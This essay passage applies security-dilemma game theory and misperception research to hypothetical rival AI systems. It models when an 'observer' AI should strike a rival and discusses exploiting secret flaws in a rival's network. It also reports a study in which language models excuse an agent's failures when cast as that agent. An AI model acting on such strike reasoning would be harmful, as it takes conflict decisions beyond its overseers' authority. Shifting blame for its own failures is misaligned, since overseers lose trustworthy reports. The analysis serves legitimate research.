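The case of a single observer shows how quickly buildups should raise suspicion. Suppose one of the two AI systems, the observer, no longer knows whether its rival is a security seeker, which would hold, or an expansionist, which would strike whatever the observer did. By the earlier calculation, the observer should hold as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is a security seeker is at least 2/3. It initially puts that chance at 0.9. In each period, it sees whether the rival builds up, for example by adding running copies, and then chooses whether to hold or strike as if this were the moment of decision. A security seeker builds up with probability 0.8 per period, out of caution, and an expansionist does so with probability 0.95.

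Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the belief after one buildup:

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.72 / 0.815 ≈ 0.88

Each further buildup multiplies the odds that the rival is a security seeker by 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84.

| Buildups in a row | Belief that the rival is a security seeker | Chance of this run from a security seeker | Chance of this run from an expansionist |
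|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

The belief falls below 2/3 only after nine buildups in a row. One period of restraint changes it much more than one buildup does, because a security seeker is four times as likely as an expansionist to show restraint (0.2 against 0.05). After eight buildups, one pause would raise the belief from 0.69 back to 0.90. A security seeker that knew how suspicious the observer had become would have a strong reason to pause, but in Kydd's model states are unsure how much their rivals fear them.

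### Why the average moves the right way

Each buildup lowers the observer's belief that the rival is a security seeker, but if the rival is one, the belief rises slightly on average. A security seeker builds up 80 per cent of the time, which lowers the belief from 0.9 to 0.883, and shows restraint 20 per cent of the time, which raises it from 0.9 to 0.973. The average is 0.8 × 0.883 + 0.2 × 0.973 = 0.901.

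The average can never fall if the observer's probabilities are right. Let *p* be the observer's current belief that the rival is a security seeker. For each possible observation, let *s* be its probability if the rival is a security seeker and *e* its probability if the rival is an expansionist. The observation's overall probability is *m* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*, and Bayes' rule gives the new belief *r* = *ps*/*m*.

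1. Before it knows which type it faces, the observer should weight each possible new belief by *m*. Since *mr* = *ps* and the values of *s* add up to 1, the average of *r* is exactly *p*. A rational observer cannot expect its own belief to move in either direction.
2. If the rival is in fact a security seeker, the observations occur with probabilities *s* instead. Since *s* = *mr*/*p*, the average new belief is the sum of *mr*²/*p*, which is the average of *r*² in step 1 divided by *p*.
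3. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, which here is *p*². The average new belief is therefore at least *p*²/*p*, or *p*.

The average stays at *p* only if nothing the observer might see would change its belief. The same argument applies in every later period, starting from the observer's belief at that point. The argument fails if the observer's probabilities are wrong, for example if it underestimates how often peaceful systems build up.

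This result is less reassuring for any particular security seeker. If the observer keeps watching, the chance that its belief in a true security seeker will fall below 2/3 at some point is about 21 per cent. This is higher than the 13 per cent chance of nine buildups at the start because a bad run can also come later. Other buildup probabilities could not raise the risk above about 22 per cent, as long as the observer knew them. The odds against a true security seeker start at 1 to 9 and stay the same on average, so they can reach 1 to 2, which corresponds to a belief of 2/3, at most two times in nine.

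An observer that only watched would almost always recover from such a run, and its belief would eventually approach 1. But an observer that acts on its belief strikes as soon as the belief falls below 2/3, and then it cannot learn that it was wrong. Mistaken trust can also be fatal if the rival is an expansionist, but a system that holds can still change its mind until the rival strikes.

Even a security-seeking rival will not hold if it has lost trust in the observer, so the observer has to consider the rival's trust as well as its motives. If the observer is 90 per cent sure that its rival is a security seeker, it should hold only if it thinks there is at most a 26 per cent chance that such a rival has lost trust. This is because the rival must be at least 2/3 likely to hold, and 0.9 × 0.74 is about 2/3. The observer could even be certain that its rival is peaceful but about to strike out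 of fear. It would then get 2 by striking and 0 by holding, and more evidence of the rival's peaceful motives would make no difference.

### How a few committed armers tip the rest

In Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model, very little doubt can be enough to start this kind of fear. Two players decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, each gets 0. Building has a cost *c* that varies between players, and each player knows only its own. A player that stays unarmed while the other builds loses *d*, which is larger than any possible cost. A player that builds alone makes a small gain. The few players whose cost is below that gain will build whatever the other does, while everyone else wants to match the other player.

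Suppose that the loss *d* from not building when the other player does is 10, the gain from building alone is 0.1, and the cost of building, *c*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Only 1.25 per cent of players are then committed armers. But a 1.25 per cent risk of losing 10, together with the probable gain of 0.1, makes building worthwhile for anyone whose cost is below about 0.22, which is 2.8 per cent of players. That larger risk makes building worthwhile for anyone whose cost is below about 0.38, which is 4.7 per cent. After ten steps of this reasoning about half of all players build, and after fourteen steps all of them do.

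Each player works through all these steps at the start, without observing anything, and builds, although all of them would prefer that neither side did. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this is the only equilibrium, however small the gain and therefore the share of committed armers.

The proof depends on the multiplier condition. For every possible cost *c*, the share of players with costs no higher than *c*, multiplied by *d*, must be at least *c*. There are then always enough players just above the current threshold to keep the chain going. If 1.25 per cent of players were committed armers and all the rest had costs between 5 and 8, the chain would stop at the first step, because nobody would have a cost near 0.22. Kydd's 1997 model has no such chain for a similar reason. Its states are either greedy or not, and when greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm.

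A few players who are committed to arming can lead everyone else to arm only if players are very unsure about one another's costs. This chain reaction also fails to start if one player's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. Copies of a single AI model might predict one another well enough to avoid the problem. Systems from many developers, with different owners and goals, would be closer to the population in which everyone arms.

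### Doubt about attack and defence

In Acharya and Ramsay's model, two states can fail to cooperate even when each is certain that the other would return cooperation. Neither knows the exact balance between attack and defence. If attack has the advantage, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and each should strike whatever the other does. If defence has the advantage, they are in a stag hunt, and the payoffs in the first table above meet the model's requirements for one.

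Each state makes its own estimate of the balance, with a small error. A higher estimate means that the balance looks more favourable to defence, and a state with a low enough estimate is sure that it is in a prisoner's dilemma. In the simplest versions, the other side's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than one's own. If a state would hold at some estimates, there must be a lowest estimate at which either side would hold. Half the time, a state with that estimate faces an opponent whose estimate is lower and who therefore strikes. The chance that the opponent holds is then at most 1/2, but holding is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 2/3, so the state should strike. This contradicts the assumption that it would hold, so neither state holds at any estimate.

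The error can be extremely small, because the problem comes from beliefs about beliefs. In one of Acharya and Ramsay's examples, a state knows that defence has the advantage if its estimate is above zero by more than the largest possible error. If the estimate is above zero by more than twice that error, the state also knows that the other side knows this. At more than three times the error, it also knows that the other side knows that it knows. To hold, a state needs enough confidence at every step of this endless series, and no estimate can give it that.

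Acharya and Ramsay offer the endless series as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their rivals see them. Nobody reasons through such a series. They think the model suits the situation before the First World War but not the one before the Second, when the doubt was about Germany's aims. The result also depends on the payoffs. If striking a holder were worth 1 instead of 3, a system would need only a 40 per cent chance that the other would hold, and peace would again be possible.

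For AI systems, the assumption about attack and defence is fairly plausible, because a system cannot easily tell how many software flaws its rival has already found. The payoffs are less certain, because they depend on how well a system could survive a first strike.

### Why not make a deal?

The arguments so far leave out negotiation. Fearon points out that war is costly, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. An explanation of war must show why they fail to reach it, and he finds the usual spiral story incomplete because it does not. If a state foresees that its rival will attack in response to its arming, the story does not explain why the two did not make a deal first. If the state does not foresee the attack, the story does not explain why talking did not correct the mistake. Fearon thinks communication would easily solve a stag hunt, and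 he finds it farfetched that two states would fail at one if coordination were their only problem.

Talk may not be very effective, because each side wants the other to disarm whatever its own plans are, so even committed armers have strong reason to claim that they are peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström still found an equilibrium in which costless messages carry information. Players with high costs of arming truthfully say that they are doves. Committed armers and others with very low costs also say that they are doves, because they hope to arm against a trusting opponent. Players with fairly low costs say that they are hawks.

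If both players say "hawk", neither builds, since each has shown that it is not a committed armer. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", the sincere doves stay unarmed and accept a small risk that the other is lying. The self-declared hawks get into more arms races, but they always know what the other side will do. Their messages also remove them from the group of possible doves, which stops the chain reaction that would otherwise lead everyone to arm. If committed armers are rare enough, talking reduces the probability of an arms race from one to nearly zero.

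Acharya and Ramsay found that messages do not help in the cases they could solve, given small errors of the kind described above. In one case, only one side can speak, and it has a finite number of messages. In the other, each side can choose between two messages, and striking a holder is almost as good as peace. Players in the 2004 model have reasons to send different messages because their costs of arming differ. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, both sides are unsure about the same fact, so those reasons disappear. Acharya and Ramsay leave open whether some richer form of talk would work.

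Even a settlement both sides want may be impossible to enforce. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help, because the first betrayal may be fatal.

Suppose two sides dispute something worth 1, and whoever attacks first wins it with probability 0.7. If war costs each side 0.1, the first attacker can expect 0.6. Each side would then need a share of at least 0.6 to keep a deal, which is impossible because the shares can't add up to more than 1. If war costs each side 0.25, each needs only 0.45 and a deal can last. More generally, no deal is safe if attacking first instead of second raises the probability of winning (here by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4) by more than the two sides' combined costs of war.

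This is a good answer to the question about bargaining, but it gives only limited support to the spiral model, because the gunslingers know each other's motives perfectly and would fight without becoming more suspicious. Fearon also doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war in this direct way. European leaders in July 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons, and they did not reason like the gunslingers. He thinks such advantages mostly reduce the range of possible deals, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome. Powell (2006) links pre-emptive attacks, preventive wars, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. In each, a large and rapid shift in power can make bargaining fail.

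Secrecy about strength is another obstacle to peace. In their 2024 survey, Baliga and Sjöström explain that if two sides are unsure only about each other's preferences, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to their military strength, and both will accept. If they are unsure about strength itself, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even with an enforceable treaty. A strong side will accept only a large share, so a weak side will pretend to be strong unless doing so risks war.

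Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate. Russia would not have believed general claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to succeed. An AI system that knew of secret flaws in a rival's network would be in a similar position, because the rival could repair any flaw the system revealed to prove its strength.

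### Whether security seekers recognise one another in time

The political scientist Randall Schweller objected in 1996 that security seekers should eventually recognise one another. If they do, they have little reason to fight, so a lasting conflict suggests that at least one side wants more than security. Kydd took a similar view in another 1997 article, *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing: Why Security Seekers Do Not Fight Each Other*.

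The example with nine buildups partly supports them. If the observer never struck and the other system was a security seeker, the observer's odds that it was one would typically grow by about 15 per cent per period. At that rate, the observer's belief would rise from 0.9 to 0.99 in about 17 periods. That may be too long if either system could gain a decisive advantage sooner.

Recognition also requires the two types to behave differently, and an expansionist has reason to act like a security seeker. If it reduced its buildups from 95 per cent of periods to the security seeker's 80 per cent, the observer could not tell the two apart, and the belief would stay at 0.9 indefinitely. Buildups would then not raise suspicion either.

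It is also not always enough for each side to believe privately that the other is peaceful. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, states strike even when both already believe this. The chain of suspicion fails in Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model when one player's preferences are common knowledge, which requires much more than private conviction.

It is also risky to infer from a war that one side must have been an expansionist. The observer in the example strikes when its belief that the rival is a security seeker has just fallen below 2/3. If its probabilities are right, nearly two-thirds of the rivals it strikes are security seekers.

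## Why people read defensive moves as hostile

The observer in the example with nine buildups knew how often a peaceful rival builds up, but governments have to estimate it. Jervis's psychological argument implies that their estimates are too low, because they forget that they look dangerous to others. A government that starts with too low an estimate can reason correctly from it and still end up fighting a rival that wanted peace.

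### From "we are peaceful" to "they are aggressive"

Seen from inside one government, the argument has four steps:

1. We have no intention of attacking.
2. The other side knows that.
3. Its weapons therefore can't be a precaution against us.
4. It must want them for aggression.

If the government is a security seeker, the first step is true. The mistake is in the second step, and the last two follow from it, at least when the rival has no third country to fear. Jervis observes in *Deterrence and Perception* that statesmen know how hard it is to read other governments but generally think their own intentions are clear, especially when they don't want to expand. So they rarely try to see their own conduct from an adversary's point of view. He writes that one would expect every government to have an office for reconstructing the other side's view of the world, and every policy paper to discuss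 how foreign audiences would see each option.

His main case is Korea in 1950. As American troops moved towards the Yalu river, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders still believed that it had had no reason for alarm, so they concluded that only unremitting hostility could explain the attack. The second step had led them to a false prediction, but instead of questioning that step, they inferred the fourth from the prediction's failure.

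Recognising the problem in other people's quarrels doesn't seem to help people much in their own. India saw the Chinese point of view clearly in 1950, but when China attacked it in 1962, India regarded the attack as unprovoked and decided that future cooperation was impossible. Jervis describes a similar failure after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Even Westerners who could sympathise with the Soviet Union understood why the invasion had caused a strong reaction, while Soviet leaders apparently thought the reaction was part of a hostile plan that would have gone ahead without the invasion.

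The second step can also be built into a policy. Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, explained Jackson's view that the United States should build up its arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions. If the Russians were aggressive, it would need the arms, and if they weren't, it would only have wasted some money. This reasoning leaves out the harm of frightening a country that only wants security.

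People who make this mistake also misjudge why a rival might fight. According to Jervis, a state trying to deter another nearly always thinks its rival is tempted by possible gains, when the rival often expects grave losses if it does nothing. Japan in 1941 and China in 1950 both feared such losses. When a rival does something unexpected and unwelcome, decision-makers usually conclude that they misread its motives rather than its situation.

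However, reading the situation correctly would not always bring peace. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis finds it hard, even in retrospect, to think of ways the West could have made Japan secure. Japan's expectations came from a long history of Western domination in China and Western refusal to treat Japan as an equal, and no reassurance in 1941 could have undone that.

### What a wrong expectation costs

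The earlier example can show how much damage the second step does. Keep its numbers, with a starting belief of 0.9 and an expansionist that builds up in 95 per cent of periods, but let the observer think that a security seeker, having nothing to fear, would do so in only 30 per cent of them instead of the true 80. After one buildup its belief is:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.27 / 0.365 ≈ 0.74

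A second buildup lowers it to 0.47, under the 2/3 threshold, so the observer strikes after two buildups in a row instead of nine. A true security seeker has a 64 per cent chance of building up in both of the first two periods.

When the observer had the right probabilities, its average belief that a true security seeker was one could never fall, but now it can. The observer starts at 0.9. Four times out of five it sees a buildup and its belief drops to 0.74, and once in five it sees restraint and its belief rises to 0.99. Its average belief after a single period is 0.79.

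More evidence makes the observer's error worse. Each buildup multiplies the odds that the rival is a security seeker by 0.3/0.95, or about 0.32, and each pause multiplies them by 0.7/0.05, or 14. At the security seeker's true rate of building up, the odds typically shrink by about a third per period. An observer that only watched would become certain that its peaceful rival was an expansionist, and if it acted on its belief instead, it would be sure to strike eventually.

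| Observer's estimate of how often a security seeker builds up (true rate 0.8) | Buildups in a row before it strikes | Average belief about a true security seeker after one period | Belief it would approach if it only watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.79 | 0 |

The long-run belief changes direction at an estimate of about 0.55. Above that, the observer is too quick to strike but would eventually learn the truth if it waited, while below it, waiting doesn't help. The observer, whether a person or a program, applies Bayes' rule correctly in every row, so better arithmetic would not fix the error. It needs a better estimate, and one source is its own record. A security seeker that checked how often it had built up would find a rate near 0.8. The second step makes it less likely to check, because our own buildups were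 so obviously defensive that they seem irrelevant to what a rival's buildups mean.

### Old images and orderly enemies

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) describes other tendencies that could make the error last. The first is that decision-makers fit new information into the theories and images they already hold, and notice mostly what they expect to see. The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman flashed playing cards at people, some with the suit colours reversed, such as black diamonds. People took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and some people mistook them for normal cards at first. Once someone had partly confirmed a guess, nothing seemed to change what they reported seeing.

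Fitting new evidence to an old image can be reasonable. Scientists would get nowhere if they revised their theories at every odd reading, and Jervis quotes the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who said that he saw the laws of nature contradicted hourly in his laboratory and put it down to experimental error. Starting from 0.9 instead of 0.5 is also a way of fitting evidence to an old image, and it is proper if the 0.9 was well founded. Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi move to his own view without keeping an open mind about whether the appeasers could explain it better, and Neville Chamberlain likewise fitted the evidence to his. Churchill was right and Chamberlain was wrong, but Jervis finds little difference in how they treated evidence. Still, he thinks the usual error, among scholars as well as statesmen, is to be too closed to new information.

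An actor can also keep its image of a rival more easily when contrary evidence arrives one piece at a time, because it can dismiss each piece as a small exception. A rival that makes ten small conciliatory gestures over ten years may therefore do less to change that image than one that makes all ten in a week. An actor that applied Bayes' rule perfectly would reach the same belief in either case.

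People also see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is. In the late 1880s Germany and the United States were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that the other's agents were obeying orders, so each mistook the other's friendly policy for a hostile one. A similar misreading weakened the limits on bombing that Britain and Germany wanted to keep early in the Second World War. Neither air force could bomb as accurately as it thought, so neither understood what its raids looked like from the ground. A government knows that its own policies come partly from internal bargaining and disobeyed instructions, but it sees only what another government ends up doing and looks for a plan behind it.

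Rivals may get little credit even for good behaviour. According to Jervis, when others act as we would like, we overestimate how far they are responding to us, and when they don't, we usually think the cause lies inside them. He adds that states often see a threatening motive in moves that a neutral observer would call at least partly cooperative. He cites how John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, viewed Nikita Khrushchev's arms cuts in the mid-1950s. Restraint is also easy to overlook. A crisis or a new weapon attracts attention, while a troop withdrawal, such as the Soviet one from Finland after the Second World War, can pass almost unnoticed.

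In the example this would be disastrous, because pauses restored the observer's belief that it faced a security seeker. Suppose the observer has the right probabilities but treats pauses as uninformative, perhaps because it believes its own threats caused them. Its belief can then only fall, so it strikes after the ninth buildup, however many pauses come in between. A security seeker reaches its ninth buildup in about eleven periods on average. The observer is therefore certain to strike a true security seeker eventually, whereas it had a 21 per cent chance of ever doing so when it gave pauses their proper weight.

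More doubt might protect people from these misreadings, but they tend to be overconfident. When experimenters asked people for a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the right answer to a factual question, the range contained it only about 75 per cent of the time. After a little clinical training, people made more mistakes about others' psychological states, because they now thought they could detect all sorts of peculiar conditions. Jervis suspects that decision-makers similarly overrate their ability to pick up subtle clues to a rival's intentions.

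### What the laboratory shows

Most of this evidence comes from history, where the analyst chooses the cases. Experiments on attribution, or how people explain behaviour, test one part of the argument under more controlled conditions: that people infer character from conduct. In a 1995 review, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Patrick Malone state that an observer shouldn't conclude that someone was disposed to do something if a strong enough outside force was pushing them towards it.

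Edward Jones and Victor Harris found in *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967) that people make too little allowance for a lack of choice when they infer someone's attitudes from what that person does. Students read short essays for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimated each writer's real view on a scale from 10 (strongly against) to 70 (strongly for). When the students believed the writers had chosen their side, they rated the pro-Castro writer at about 60 and the anti-Castro writer at about 17. When they knew the writers had had no choice, the ratings were 44 and 23. The gap should have vanished or nearly vanished, but it only shrank from about 42 points to 21. Some of the remaining gap may have been reasonable, since a student who can argue well for Castro on demand may be slightly more sympathetic to him than average.

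Lee Ross named this habit the "fundamental attribution error" in 1977. In an experiment he published that year with Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz, students were randomly assigned to be questioners or contestants in a quiz. The questioners wrote ten hard questions about anything they happened to know, and the contestants answered about four of them. Observers then rated the general knowledge of both on a 100-point scale, giving the questioners 82 and the contestants 49. According to a Lumen Learning textbook, the observers didn't allow enough for the advantage of choosing the questions. The contestants made the same mistake about themselves. The questioners rated the two roles almost equally, at 54 and 51, presumably because they knew how they had picked the questions.

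That last result makes it hard to apply the experiment directly to security dilemmas. In the quiz, the person who created the other's difficulty saw it best, whereas in Jervis's account the government that frightens its rival doesn't notice. The error also differs. Jones and Harris's readers knew about the pressure on the writers but gave it too little weight, while a government that has taken the second step doesn't believe its rival is under any pressure. It can follow Gilbert and Malone's rule exactly and still conclude that its rival is aggressive. The experiments are therefore evidence of a related mistake, which would make the one Jervis describes worse where both occur.

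In *The Actor and the Observer* (1971), Jones and Richard Nisbett argued that people explain their own actions by the situation and other people's actions by character. In one of the best-known tests of this idea, published by Nisbett and colleagues in 1973, male students explained why they liked their girlfriends and why their best friends liked theirs. For themselves, they gave roughly twice as many reasons about the girlfriend as about their own personality, while for their friends they gave about as many reasons about the girlfriend as about the friend's personality. Two governments with this habit would each see their own arms as a response to circumstances and the other's as a reflection of character.

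But the habit may not exist in general. Bertram Malle pooled 173 published studies in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (2006). The average difference between how people explained their own behaviour and how they explained other people's was between −0.02 and 0.10 standard deviations, depending on the measure, where 0.2 usually counts as small. Correcting for journals' possible preference for positive results brought the average to zero. Scholars had kept citing a handful of supportive studies for decades, while many that found no difference, or the opposite one, never reached the textbooks.

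Malle's result refutes the claim that people always excuse themselves by their situation and blame others for their character, but it doesn't affect most of Jervis's argument. A mistaken belief about what a rival knows differs from a general style of explanation, and the studies Malle pooled didn't test for it. Malle's result doesn't contradict Jones and Harris's finding either, because they compared observers' judgements with the pressure on the actor, whereas Malle compared observers with actors. Both findings are correct if people attribute too much to character in themselves as well as in others.

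Malle also found two opposite patterns behind the average. People did explain their own part in negative events by the situation and other people's part by character, but for positive events they did the reverse. A rival's buildup is bad news for the observer and its restraint is good news, so the two patterns together resemble the case of Dulles and Khrushchev, with the observer attributing the arms to the rival's nature and the cuts to its circumstances. The match is loose, because a typical negative event in this research is a failure or a misdeed, and a state that builds up its forces doesn't regard the buildup as either. Jervis himself warned against applying psychology to states without great care, because states aren't individuals.

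### Tests on rivals and on fear

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek studied the security dilemma more directly, in parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States (*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, 2024). They found patterns of thinking in both countries that fit the security dilemma. They also tested whether it helps to get people to consider the other side's point of view, and concluded that scholars had overstated the benefits. Doing so could even backfire when people saw the other side as a threat to their identity or goals.

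This seriously weakens the case for using empathy to correct the second step. Imagining a rival's view corrects the estimate in the table only if one imagines a frightened rival, and someone who imagines an ambitious one may become more alarmed. The respondents were ordinary citizens. Officials with access to intelligence might behave differently, but the cases of Acheson and India in 1962 give little reason to expect them to do much better.

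Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi tested pre-emption in *Preemptive Strike* (2013). Two players could each press a button that cost the presser a little and the other player much more, and that took away the other player's chance to press. Nobody could make money by attacking, so both did best if neither did. Players nevertheless attacked more often when both had a button than when only one did. Spite could motivate attacks in either version, but players had reason to attack out of fear only when the other player could attack them.

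The game has the structure of a stag hunt, and it shows that people can fail to cooperate in one even when they are playing for small sums of money and have no history of hostility. This doesn't establish that they misjudged each other, because some players do attack, so a player who expected an attack may have been right. The result is therefore as compatible with Schelling's reciprocal fear as with Jervis's psychology. The game also doesn't test what happens when two sides can watch each other for years before they decide.

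### The opposite mistake

Jervis thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, but he is rightly cautious about this. Scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations, so they know little about how accurately friendly states see each other. A single case also can't prove a judgement of probability wrong, since a statesman who thought a rival was probably aggressive may have assessed the odds correctly even if it wasn't.

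Jervis doubts that wishful thinking is as common as people suppose, though it is the popular explanation for the opposite mistake of reading hostile moves as defensive. When people's hopes and expectations conflict, they seem to interpret evidence to fit their expectations. In the 1960s, the United States would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but it read ambiguous evidence as a sign that it was not. Its misjudgement of the political climate in Cuba in April 1961 looks like wishful thinking, but it also followed from a theory that communist governments are unpopular. Jervis makes a partial exception for the appeasers, whose fear of war did influence how they saw Hitler.

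Expectations can also explain much of that failure. British and French statesmen in the 1930s knew from Napoleon's example that a state might have unlimited ambitions, but they didn't recognize Hitler as such a case. Many people then believed that misunderstandings had largely caused the First World War and that more farsighted diplomacy could have prevented it, so the statesmen applied the spiral model to Hitler.

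Jervis names two exceptions to his rule, in which statesmen did allow for a rival's fear. The British in the 1930s thought that German hostility came largely from a fear of encirclement, and the Israelis before the war of 1973 thought that Egypt feared an attack. Both ended up at war with the state they had thought was afraid. These two cases show that empathy can be dangerous, but not that it is usually mistaken. In the example, an observer that blamed every buildup on fear would assume that security seekers build up in 95 per cent of periods, just as expansionists do, so its belief would stay at 0.9 whatever the rival did.

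Training can push people the other way. In one experiment, advanced students of police administration saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Jervis suggests that diplomats acquire a similar readiness to see aggression. The British opponents of appeasement were more likely than its supporters to have professional knowledge of foreign affairs, and they were right about Hitler. But Jervis also thought that the permanent officials of the Foreign Office overestimated German aggressiveness before 1914, though he was less sure twenty years after writing this. If they did overestimate it, professionals brought much the same suspicion to both periods, and their skill had little to do with whether it was correct.

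Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, gives modern cases of both errors, failing to deter and provoking an adversary by trying to deter it. In July 1990 the American ambassador April Glaspie failed to convey to Saddam Hussein that the United States would use force if necessary to preserve Kuwait's sovereignty. Khrushchev believed the United States would try to overthrow Cuba's government, and in 1962 he provoked a crisis by putting nuclear missiles there to deter the attempt. Schaub also counts Acheson's speech in early 1950, which placed South Korea outside the American defensive perimeter, as a failure to deter. Acheson made the opposite mistake over the Yalu within a year.

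Some errors that look psychological may have other causes, since an organisation can misjudge an adversary even if each person in it reasons well. Some officials see it as their job to suspect everyone. Schaub complains that American military doctrine requires intelligence staff to predict an adversary's intentions but includes little guidance beyond analysing its capabilities, so they are likely to substitute capabilities for intentions. In the 1930s the British overestimated the damage from each ton of German bombs by a factor of 25. Jervis argues that this was convenient for nearly everyone, because the Royal Air Force owed its independence to the importance of bombing, the appeasers could point to the destruction war would bring, and their opponents could demand more aircraft.

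Because one mistake can do more harm than the other, Jervis warns that decision-makers who corrected their bias would not necessarily be better off. But an observer should allow for the worse mistake when it decides how to act, rather than when it estimates the rival's intentions. In the example, the 2/3 threshold already does this. If the observer also lowers its estimate of the probability that the rival is a security seeker, it counts the same danger twice and attacks security seekers that, by its own values, it should leave alone.

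## How language models judge a rival's intentions

Language models may make these errors too, because they learned to explain behaviour from text that people wrote, and much of that text is about conflicts in which the writer attributes the rival's actions to its character but gives reasons for their own side's. But models might not need to make them, because they have no self-image to protect and developers can train or instruct them to give circumstances their proper weight.

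The second guess is weaker than it looks if Jervis is right that the error starts when a government assumes that others know its intentions. Vanity may contribute, but it isn't necessary. A model playing a government could make the same error without any motive, because its instructions state its own aims but describe its rival only from outside.

### Who gets the blame for a failure

The clearest evidence of a human-like bias concerns failed tasks rather than hostility. For *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures and told it to leave the cause open. In half, an AI agent worked for a person; in the rest, one agent planned a task that another carried out. Six models then judged each case twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer, choosing each time between an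 internal cause, such as faulty logic, and an external one, such as vague instructions. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how often each model blamed the agent.

| Model | Agent worked for a person: judged as the agent | Same cases, judged as a reviewer | Agent worked with another agent: judged as the agent | Same cases, judged as a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95% | 99% | 45% | 65% |
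| GPT-5 | 73% | 94% | 43% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 96% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 96% | 39% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 80% | 35% | 61% |
| QwQ-32B | 77% | 92% | 32% | 53% |

Every model blamed the agent less when placed in the agent's role than when judging it from outside. In 258 of the 1,200 pairs of answers, the model excused the agent when in its role but blamed it from outside, while the opposite happened in only 45. Inconsistency alone can't explain this difference, because it would produce about as many switches in each direction.

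This is the actor-observer asymmetry. Malle found that it averages about zero in people, but that it appears for negative events and reverses for positive ones. Every case in this test is a failure, so the result is compatible with his. A test that included successes would show whether the asymmetry also reverses in models.

The table also contains the closest available data on whether models judge other AI systems differently from people. Reviewers nearly always blamed the agent when it had worked for a person, but looked for the cause elsewhere in 35 to 47 per cent of cases when it had worked with another agent. So models may be more willing to blame another AI system than a person. But the two halves of the test contain different failures, and none of them involved an intent to harm. Developers also train models to serve users, which could teach them to take the blame for a user's vague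 request.

Instructions did not reliably remove the bias. Li and colleagues report that a model told to "be objective" typically produces defensive justifications, and that forcing it to take the opposing view leads to groundless self-blame. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek also had disappointing results with perspective-taking in people. Li and colleagues had more success training a small model to state its first reaction, argue against it from the evidence and then settle on a cause, with rewards for correct answers. They tested it on two sets of tasks with checkable causes. On one, it showed the self-excusing pattern in 5 per cent of cases, against 14 to 25 per cent for three larger models without this training. On the other, its rate was 10 per cent, the same as the best of the larger models.

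Such training needs cases with a known right answer. These are easy to create for failed database queries but harder to find for a state's intentions. Historians still disagree, for example, about whether Germany was a security seeker in 1914.

The asymmetry also differs from a general tendency to blame character. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) measures the fundamental attribution error by comparing how a model explains a controversial act when it plays the person responsible and when it plays an onlooker. A model that blamed character equally in both roles would appear unbiased on this measure, even if it was making the mistake that Jones and Harris found.

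### Charitable until given a reason

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that models attributed less malice to an ordinary person than human readers did, which is evidence against a general habit of assuming hostility. In their scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided, and either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the clinic, the authorities or the press. Human readers suspected to some degree that the doctor wanted to harm or embarrass his colleague. The study's main model, Gemma 4 12B, rated that motive lower than people did in every version, by 0.5 to 1 point on a six-point scale. Nine other models also attributed less malice than people did to a doctor who reported the fraud.

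The difference was larger when respondents could answer in their own words. In a similar story about an insurance employee, 8 to 16 per cent of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1 per cent of Gemma's. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, 55 to 93 per cent of Gemma's answers mentioned a malicious motive. When they instead added a sentence of the same length about moving an armchair, the share rose to no more than 7 per cent.

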